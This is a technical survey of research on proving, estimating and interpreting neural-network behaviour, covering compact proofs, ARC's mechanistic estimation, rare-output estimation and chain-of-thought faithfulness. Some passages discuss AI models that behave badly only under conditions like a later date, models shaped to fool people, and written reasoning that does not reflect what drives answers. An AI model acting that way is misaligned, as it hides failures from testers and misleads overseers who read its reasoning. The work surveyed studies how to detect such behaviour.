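To look for the smallest circuit, the algorithm collects groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Under the same condition, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group. For example, if removing a and b together breaks the network, and so does removing b and c, then b alone is the smallest set that includes a member of each group. Collecting only groups of up to three components took thousands of proofs per image on the digit network. In general, this only gives a lower limit on the smallest circuit's size and doesn't identify the circuit.

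These networks are smaller than a single MLP layer of GPT-2, and none contains attention. With text, a continuous region would also contain many points that match no real input, and it might still miss a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff's boxes have the same weakness.

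## Bounding and estimating behaviour over all inputs

A transformer that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. A computer can run the model on all of them, but with ten numbers there would be more than 10¹⁸, too many to check. Someone who understands how the model works should need to check far fewer cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this idea to measure understanding. A compact proof establishes a bound on a model's performance in far fewer steps than checking every input would take.

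### Finding the largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seed, to output the largest of four numbers. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the last number's direct effect on the output, which bypasses the head.

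Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the model's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, and the proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

The first way to reduce the number of inputs to check relies on attention adding up a separate contribution from each position. Take the input 12, 50, 7, 30, and suppose 49 is the answer most likely to beat 50. Apart from a common scaling, which can't change the winner, each position adds its own amount to 49's lead over 50. Replacing both 12 and 7 with whichever of them adds more to that lead therefore can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. So if the model is right on 12, 50, 12, 30 and on 7, 50, 7, 30, it is also right on the original. (This ignores the small effects of position, which the proof covers by assuming the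 worst order.) The proof only needs to check inputs made from the largest number, the last number and one other, which leaves 87,360 combinations. Gross and colleagues call it cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

Shorter proofs bound the worst case for each part of the model separately. For example, a proof can take the most harmful effect that any last number could have through the direct path and assume that effect for every possible largest number. This avoids checking every pair of last and largest numbers, but it combines worst cases that may never occur together.

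Adding the separate worst cases of two terms can give a loose bound when both terms depend on the same quantity, but moving some of the shared variation into one term can tighten it. Suppose a margin is f + g, and both terms depend on the same number y. In a made-up case, f is at least 0 when y = 1 and at least 10 when y = 2, while g is within 1 of 10 when y = 1 and within 1 of 0 when y = 2. Adding the separate worst cases gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1. If we instead add g's average for each y to f, the new f is always at least 10 and the rest of g is at least −1, so the bound rises to 9. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick", and it doubled the accuracy they could prove with one of their shorter proofs.

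These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models. Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Separate worst cases, with mean+diff | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
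| Separate worst cases, without it | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Attention and direct path also simplified | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |
| Direct path simplified, with a crude error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% | 2^13 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its lower bound on accuracy is less than five percentage points below the brute-force figure. It still leaves about 787,000 inputs unsettled, while the models get only about 13,000 wrong. The simplifications in the last two rows save no operations at this size, but they would in larger models.

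More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for the same proof length. Several proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Models that fit this assumption more closely had higher proven accuracy, although the relationship was loose (the highest R² was 0.41). The team could not shorten the part of the proof about copying. They knew that the head copies numbers, but not how it copies 64 of them through a 32-dimensional space, so they had to multiply out the matrices in full.

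### How small errors empty the bound

The attention scores come from a product of several weight matrices, and one component of this product is about 620 times the size of the next largest. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation and introduce only a small error in each. But the proof has to cover the worst possible combination of these errors. For the attention scores, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proven accuracy became trivial.

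This happens because worst-case errors grow much faster than typical ones. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but in the worst case it is 100. After three such stages, the typical error is about 1,000 and the worst case is a million. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers, in which case studying the network further would not make the proof work.

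### From hand-written proofs to crosscoders

A person had to write these proofs for one task and one kind of model. Yip et al. applied the approach to modular addition in 2024. In 2025, Wu et al. applied it to group operations, a family of rules for combining elements that includes modular addition. They found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same proof length.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), posted in June, aims to remove the hand work. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. A general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has one. The recipe follows the error from layer to layer:

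ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + τ_l

Here ε_l bounds the gap between the true activations at layer *l* and the crosscoder's version of them. K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. τ_l is the new error, which arises because the layer doesn't map the crosscoder's version of one layer's activations exactly to the crosscoder's version of the next layer's. If every layer adds an error of 1 and can stretch differences tenfold, the bound grows from 1 to 11, then 111, then 1,111.

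Part of τ_l comes from features that interact. To keep the calculation short, the recipe treats each MLP neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered on a given input. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, that feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's benefit with the penalty, compared with 10% without it.

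The bound is informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The simplified derivation also omits the embedding and unembedding steps and how attention combines positions. A full proof would need smaller interaction errors and a way to stop them from growing with depth. The crosscoder is also a problem, because its reconstructions preserved over 90% of performance at the first layer but only 13% at the last.

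### Giving up on worst cases

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that strict proofs can scale, so it proposes assuming that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has found a relation between them. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but 1/10 is the sensible estimate until someone finds a pattern. Unlike a proof, such an argument can prove wrong when someone finds new structure.

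For the models that find the largest of four numbers, an ARC visitor wrote an estimate that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its results were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

Without a proof, there has to be another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained:

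total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which turns out to output TRUE every time. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which costs one bit, so the total is 256 bits. Better explanations lower it:

| What the explanation notes | Its own cost | Surprise that remains | Total |
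|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE ¾ of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit is exactly the negation of the other, so the circuit computes "X or not X", which is always true. The 23-bit total includes the earlier observations. The circuit's designer had chosen one half at random and derived the other from it, so there is no further pattern to find. In general, ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the network.

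### Competing with random sampling

Surprise is hard to measure in practice, so ARC now mostly uses a simpler standard, which is that a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. A mechanistic estimate of a model's behaviour is computed from the model's internal structure, not from sampled outputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, states this as the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture M there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there should be an explanation π, no longer than θ up to a constant factor, such that for every tolerance ε

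average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² · average over c of Var_x M_θ(c, x)

The estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model. The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging that many random runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to match the accuracy of averaging 10,000 runs. The extra input c selects a question about the model at random. Without c, there would be only one question, and the explanation could simply contain its answer.

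The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not extrapolate from the inputs it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose the structure found so far suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs checked, out of 2^n. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, because nothing found so far connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that to exist, and the estimator must be given this explanation to return 1.

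The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some facts have no explanation. A function of 100 bits might depend on only ten of them and return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations by chance. The explanation can record which ten bits matter, but the estimator still has to run through the combinations, and if it has time for only half of them it will do little better than sampling. ARC hopes for much larger gains in trained networks because they contain more structure. For example, if a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

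The explanation is an input to an algorithm, so no person has to read it, and ARC expects it to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible. It is useful only if it makes the estimates accurate, whereas a short program recovered from a circuit can be useful because someone understands it. The estimator doesn't check that the explanation is true, so a false explanation can produce a false estimate, which can't happen with a proof. ARC accepts the lack of checking because it wants accuracy on average over training runs.

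### Where estimates already win

For a single neuron with Gaussian inputs, calculating the average output directly is more accurate than sampling. Suppose the neuron computes max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Then 3x₁ + 4x₂ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

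After the first layer, the activations are no longer Gaussian or independent. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this by tracking the activations' cumulants, which include means, variances and covariances, as well as higher-order terms that are zero for a Gaussian distribution. The method computes the cumulants layer by layer and keeps only those up to a chosen order. Raising the order makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

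For MLPs with random weights, width n and a fixed number of layers, the team proved that their method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. With four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling across a range of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

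These networks were untrained, so there was nothing to explain and π could be left empty. The result also gets weaker with depth. Trained networks are the real test, and in 2025 ARC reported only partial progress on a two-layer MLP with only the second layer trained.

### A network with 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. ARC tests them on random Gaussian inputs.

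The smallest of the three networks it describes has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input. The difference between its two logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions the coefficients always give the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so mistakes occur only in very thin slices. Estimating the error rate from this takes a handful of operations and gives about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The total surprise is about 40 bits, 22 of which come from the two near-equalities. ARC considers this network fully understood.

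Checking regions one by one would not work for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands this network too.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what some of the neurons do. Neuron 2 holds the largest number seen up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. After the inputs 3 and 5, neuron 2 is at about 3 and neuron 4 at about 2. If the next input is 4, neuron 2 moves to 3 + 2 = 5 and neuron 4 to max(4 − 5, 0) = 0. Other neurons track the largest number with one position left out. This helps because the maximum changes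 only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

The analysis covered five of the trained network's neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to the hand-built design. ARC also did not work out how much error its approximations caused, so it has no good mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has publicly challenged others to match that performance with a mechanistic estimate and says success would be a major breakthrough. It suggests ruling out lucky guesses by adding noise to the weights and measuring a method's average error over many altered copies.

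The task is trivial for a language model, the network would fit on a page, and experienced researchers can say in some detail what parts of it do. But by ARC's standard, they still can't explain its 95% accuracy.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a model does something so rare that random sampling would probably miss it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in its input, but an intelligent model might notice other details that don't fit. With a good estimator, testers would only need a distribution that gives some probability to convincing inputs. If three neurons each check one detail, and the network misbehaves when all three fire, the estimator could multiply their probabilities of firing without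 anyone having to find an input that activates all three.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested simpler methods on transformers with one to four layers. They drew each input token independently and estimated how often a chosen token would get the highest logit. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

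Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution q in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change:

P(event) = average over x drawn from q of [1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0] · p(x)/q(x)

An input that is 1,000 times likelier under q than under the original distribution p gets a weight of 1/1,000. The main alternative splits each of the model's final vectors into the part that points towards the chosen token and the remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. With 100,000 runs, this gives 10 billion combinations, which a sorting method can process without going through them one at a time.

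Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. The method that uses the final vectors also treats the two parts as independent, although the calculation only makes them uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the estimate. Neither method looks for the kind of internal structure in the 2032 example, so the experiments don't yet show that understanding a language model helps predict its rare failures.

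### Can anyone find the explanations?

Under the matching sampling principle, an explanation exists, but it is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using no more compute than the training does. The algorithm follows the training because the explanation may be impossible to recover from the finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and an algorithm could in principle be hidden in a network's weights in the same way.

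A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 has published detailed objections to this plan. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of the network can explain those events. An explanation must therefore accept some facts as given, but it is worthless for safety if it may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given. A search that rewards deeper explanations might also waste its budget. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not what connects the two facts, the search might rediscover gravity and never reach the part of the network that matters. The model's success may also depend on things outside it, such as a code interpreter or the internet.

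ARC researchers answered in 2026 that they would learn facts about the data from samples and explain everything the network computes from those facts. They would prefer simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. They no longer plan to ration effort between topics, because a single explanation about as large as the network should cover all the structure the network has learned. They would treat outside tools as further facts about the environment. One of the researchers had earlier conceded that any realistic application to alignment has to solve the problem of facts learned from data.

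In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher defends using samples to learn about the data because nobody has shaped nature to fool people, whereas training may have shaped a model to do so. This seems reasonable for ordinary text, but less so for text written by other AI systems or attackers. According to the post, ARC has no non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimator that it fully understands, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but it has not turned this hope into a precise conjecture.

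The replies make the plan easier to test but don't show that it works. AlgZoo seems the fairest test available, because its inputs come from a known distribution and the objection about facts in the world doesn't apply. A method that fails on a 432-parameter AlgZoo model is unlikely to work on a language model.

### Choosing between a proof, an estimate and a sample

Sampling is the right way to estimate average performance on a distribution one can draw from. For a model that finds the largest of four numbers, testing 10,000 random inputs would give the accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, while the cubic proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 95.31%. If 100,000 runs produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. That bound applies only to the distribution sampled and is of little use for predicting performance on inputs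 chosen to cause a failure.

A proof is worth the effort when even one exception would matter or when an adversary picks the inputs. When there are too many inputs to test them all, a proof is realistic only for a small network or an isolated component with a precise specification. An accuracy bound such as 95.31% doesn't protect against an adversary, because it doesn't identify which inputs fail.

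A mechanistic estimate suits events that are too rare to sample, when a best guess is acceptable and the input distribution can be described exactly. At present this limits it to random MLPs and a few tiny trained networks. For rare outputs of a language model, importance sampling is the better choice, as long as its search can find the inputs that cause them.

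## Algorithms that run through written reasoning

Most of the circuits described so far work within a single forward pass. In a chain of thought, each pass is one step of a loop that uses the text as memory, so an extracted algorithm has to describe both what a pass does and what it adds to the text for later passes.

### What written steps add in theory

A transformer uses the same number of layers in a single pass however long the input is. In theoretical models, this limits a single pass to problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Most complexity theorists believe that this class excludes some simple sequential problems, such as simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine.

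Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps help:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need about log n of memory; no concrete problem is known where these steps help |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
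| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

For t written steps, with t at least n, their central result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right

CoT(t) is the set of problems a transformer can solve with t written steps. TIME(t) is the set a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape for memory, can solve in about t steps.

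The proof of the left-hand side builds a transformer in which each written token records one step of the Turing machine. To read the tape, the transformer must compute which cell the machine is at and find the last step that wrote there. Attention produces averages, so at position i the transformer has x/i instead of the cell number x, and the value for the same cell changes with position. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a "layer-norm hash", which normalises the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length 1. The result depends only on x, and the dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when their cell numbers match.

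However, the margins are tiny. The dot product is 0.997 for cells 3 and 4, and only about five billionths below 1 for cells 100 and 101. The proof therefore assumes idealised attention that selects only the best match, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) matches T written steps to a circuit of about T gates, where each gate can do anything a TC⁰ circuit can. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a stricter limit for models with fixed precision. With only about log n steps, these models stay within AC⁰, a class that cannot compute parity.

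*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that longer chains are strictly more powerful. For any reasonable step budget r(n) of at least n, and any ε above zero, some problem needs more than r(n) steps but no more than r(n)^(1+ε), up to constant factors. Known simulations already showed that r⁹ steps can solve problems that r steps cannot. If r and r^(1+ε) steps were equally powerful, padding the inputs with dummy symbols would show that the next level up is no stronger either. Repeating this argument would eventually reach r⁹ and contradict the known result.

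All of these theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do. They don't show that training finds such a setting, or that the written steps will be readable.

### Which state is in the text

Parity is a small example of a computation that can run through text. The model reads a string of bits and writes, after each one, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1 0 1 1, the passes go like this:

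| Pass | Bit it needs | Last written state | New state, at first only in activations | Chain after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none (counts as 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 1 0 1 |

In pass 3, the old state is in the text, while the new state exists only in the activations until the model writes it down. To test whether the model reads the old state from the text, one can change the second written state from 1 to 0 and let the model continue. If it uses the text, it will write 1 and then 0, ending with the wrong answer. If it recounts the input bits each time, it will still finish with 1.

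Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied harder versions of this task. In the hardest, A₅, the model must track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, with 60 possible states. The order of the moves matters. For example, rotating the objects in places 1, 2 and 3 and then those in 3, 4 and 5 gives a different result from doing the same two rotations in the opposite order. Among the one-layer models they compared, only an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and the transformer with a chain of thought learned A₅ at every length they trained, up to 100 moves. When they trained models on separate subsets of the moves and tested them on mixtures, the transformer with a chain of thought still got everything right, but the LSTM did not.

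To find the circuit, Zhang and colleagues replaced activations in a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with values from prompts that lead to a different state. The parts that mattered most were the first MLP, at the position of the current move, and the last few MLPs, at the position where the model writes the next state. The final MLP supplied 72% of the increase in the right state's logit, and they could match 90% of the neurons there to particular states. A typical neuron responds to many combinations of an old state and a move that all lead to the same new state.

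If a model implements a finite-state machine, it should treat two histories alike when they lead to the same state. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the sets of neurons that two prompts activate, dividing the number of shared neurons by the number active in either. This overlap should be 1 for prompts that lead to the same state and 0 for prompts that lead to different states. They averaged the same-state overlap with one minus the different-state overlap and got 0.991 out of a possible 1. They conclude that the model has recovered the finite-state machine.

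The tests with false states support this. Changing the last written state reduced accuracy on the next one to 0.017, while changing any earlier state hardly affected it. That figure alone doesn't show how the model responded to the false state. A model that always followed it would score zero, because a wrong state always leads to a wrong next state, and random guessing among 60 states would score 0.017. The decisive test is to check whether the model writes the state that follows from the false one.

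Training on chains with errors in the last state raised accuracy to 0.896. A linear classifier could usually read the correct next state from the trained model's activations even though the latest written state was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention retrieves the correct previous state from the activations at the preceding position, where the model had computed it before the experimenters substituted the false token. If so, the model's answer depends on the state in its activations rather than the one written in the text.

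A finite-state machine works for inputs of any length, but the trained model became unreliable on inputs longer than those it was trained on. It was trained on up to 20 moves, and its accuracy fell from 0.99 at 20 moves to 0.53 at 23 and zero at 30, while the LSTM remained perfect. The model's rule for changing states may be right while another part of the loop fails, such as finding the next move in a longer input. A program extracted from this model would therefore need a stated length limit.

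### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

In ordinary reasoning, there is rarely a known list of states to look for. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, ask instead whether wrong steps leave a recognisable trace inside the model. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), has four steps:

1. Replace every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, at most 128 of them active at once.
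2. For each written step, build an attribution graph at the step's last token.
3. Keep the parts that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise them in numbers. These include how many features are active and how strongly, which layers they are in, how densely they are connected, and how uncertain the model is about the next token.
4. Train a standard classifier (gradient-boosted decision trees) to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

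The data came from three tasks: Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and the school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step. For the two synthetic tasks, Zhao and colleagues also had the model write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked that its value hadn't changed. They kept only the steps on which the judge and the program agreed. They also dropped everything after the first mistake in a chain, since it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number counts as correct. On a sample of the synthetic steps, the judge agreed with people 84% of the time, while people agreed with one another 87% of the time.

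The main metric is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| CRV | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| CRV, best result after training on one other task | 61.6 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
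| CRV, trained on all three tasks | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| CRV, graph from just before the step | 68.7 | 86.0 | 70.3 |
| Right steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones | 79% | 37% | 80% |

CRV beat every method that used only the output probabilities or the raw activations, including trained probes. But it did much worse on tasks it had not been trained on. The classifier trained on GSM8K scored 45.8 on Boolean expressions, worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors look different in different tasks.

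Even the arithmetic score would mean many false alarms in practice. About 12 in every 1,000 steps are wrong. Catching 95% of them would also flag around 366 correct steps, so only about 3% of the warnings would be right.

On GSM8K, graphs built before the model wrote a step predicted errors as well as graphs built afterwards. The classifier may therefore be detecting, at least in part, that a step is hard rather than that the model carried it out badly. This casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' description of an attribution graph as an execution trace that shows where an algorithm went wrong. The connections in the graph also mattered least in a test on arithmetic. Leaving them out lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered it to 88.3.

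Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two of the model's mistakes. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14, ignoring the outer bracket. When they set to zero a strongly active feature in the graph's last layer that they associated with multiplication, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. The model also calculated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42, and strengthening a multiplication feature changed the answer to −41.

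These edits show that the features affected what the model wrote, but two hand-picked cases can't show how often such repairs would work. Blocking a multiplication feature in the last layer may just stop the model from writing a multiplication, without fixing the process that selected the wrong operation.

CRV predicts errors but does not provide proofs. A low error score does not establish that a step is correct, and the method has no specification to check the step against. The graphs also describe a modified model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research tool that requires far too much computation to check reasoning as a model produces it.

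### Right answers with invalid reasoning

If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass can provide, a standard transformer has to pass intermediate results through the text. This theoretical result gives some support for recovering the algorithm by reading the chain of thought instead of examining the activations, but the theory doesn't require those tokens to mean what they appear to mean.

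In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested to what extent a model's answers can be correct when its written steps are invalid. They used iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems. Each problem comes with a graph of which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every written step. Suppose each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If a step needs the number of glands per manatee but uses the number of manatees per marsh, the value is right but the quantity is wrong, so the checker marks the step as invalid.

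The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, with only valid reasoning in the training data. They tested 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid chains had no faults in grammar or arithmetic, so the checker could find the error only by comparing them with the problem. Some of these correct answers were probably luck, which doesn't make the chains any better as explanations. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time, because all arithmetic is modulo 23 and multiplying by zero gives zero.

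The team also trained models on damaged reasoning. In one version, they scrambled the words in the first part of each chain, which was nominally 10% of its sentences but actually 21% of its tokens. The model learned to write the scrambled block too, and none of its chains passed the checker. It still got 98.5% of the 15-operation problems right, about the same as the model trained on clean data. A model trained with 29% of the tokens scrambled scored 75%, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no reasoning at all, so the chains still helped the model in a way that a reader could not have followed.

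Training on reasoning swapped in from unrelated problems had the opposite effect. These models solved 82% of problems within the training range, compared with 88% for models that wrote no reasoning. The swapped-in reasoning therefore didn't help, and the models must have solved the problems in their activations.

Another experiment shows how a plausible program can be wrong. Models trained on clean data usually compute only the quantities needed for the question, which earlier researchers took as evidence of planning. But every training problem asks for the last quantity in the dependency graph, so a model that always works towards that quantity would write the same chains as one that plans for the question. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on 20-operation problems, and from 1.3% to 9.6%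 in a version with more irrelevant facts. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the last quantity, so the model does tend to compute it. But more than 90% of the correct chains had no extra steps, so the model could usually adjust to the new question.

Puduppully and colleagues stress that they did not measure faithfulness, which is whether a written chain reflects the model's internal computation. A chain's validity doesn't establish this, because the internal computation can be sound even when the chain is invalid, and can differ from a valid chain. They also warn against extrapolating from their small models to frontier systems.

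### Which steps change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps in ordinary language models. They stopped a chain of thought after each step and let the model finish it 50 times. The value V of a point in the chain is the share of these completions that reach the original final answer. The importance of a step is how much it changes this share:

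importance of a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks that it might have made an error. The first had no effect, but the second, about the coordinates of a point, raised the value from about 52% to about 94%.

The main experiments used three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model gave 1,800 answers to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. A step counted as consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it changed the value by more than 0.1. In the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

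Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Because the measured importance is noisy, they estimated how well a perfect judge could do. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling on one test set and a sixth on the other. Judges trained for the task did much better on wrong answers. On the first test set, 55–60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. For correct answers, the figure was only 8–16%, so the text gave little indication of which steps were decisive in a successful solution.

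A step can have zero importance by this measure and still be necessary. If a model never makes a mistake on parity, every written state has zero importance, because the model was already certain to reach the right answer. Changing one of those states could still make the answer wrong. Such edits show what later steps depend on, whereas the measure only identifies where the outcome was uncertain.

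With Qwen3's "thinking" mode switched on, the share of responses likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model has effectively solved these problems before the response begins. But the model could still write out the full solution in each of the 50 completions, so a high value at the start may only mean that the written method is reliable.

Du and colleagues' test with misleading hints is harder to explain away. They gave a model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a suggested answer. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The model still wrote reasons when given a hint, but they rarely affected its verdict. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed hints without mentioning them, but also evidence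 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

These results make written reasoning a useful source of hypotheses about the algorithm, but those hypotheses must still be tested with the same interventions as any others. The concern extends to the largest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that monitorability fell in that model.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

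Some models are built to do intermediate work without writing it down. One approach adds meaningless "pause" tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in. In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed feeding the vector at the end of one pass back in as the next input, without converting it into a word. Looped transformers run the same layers several times.

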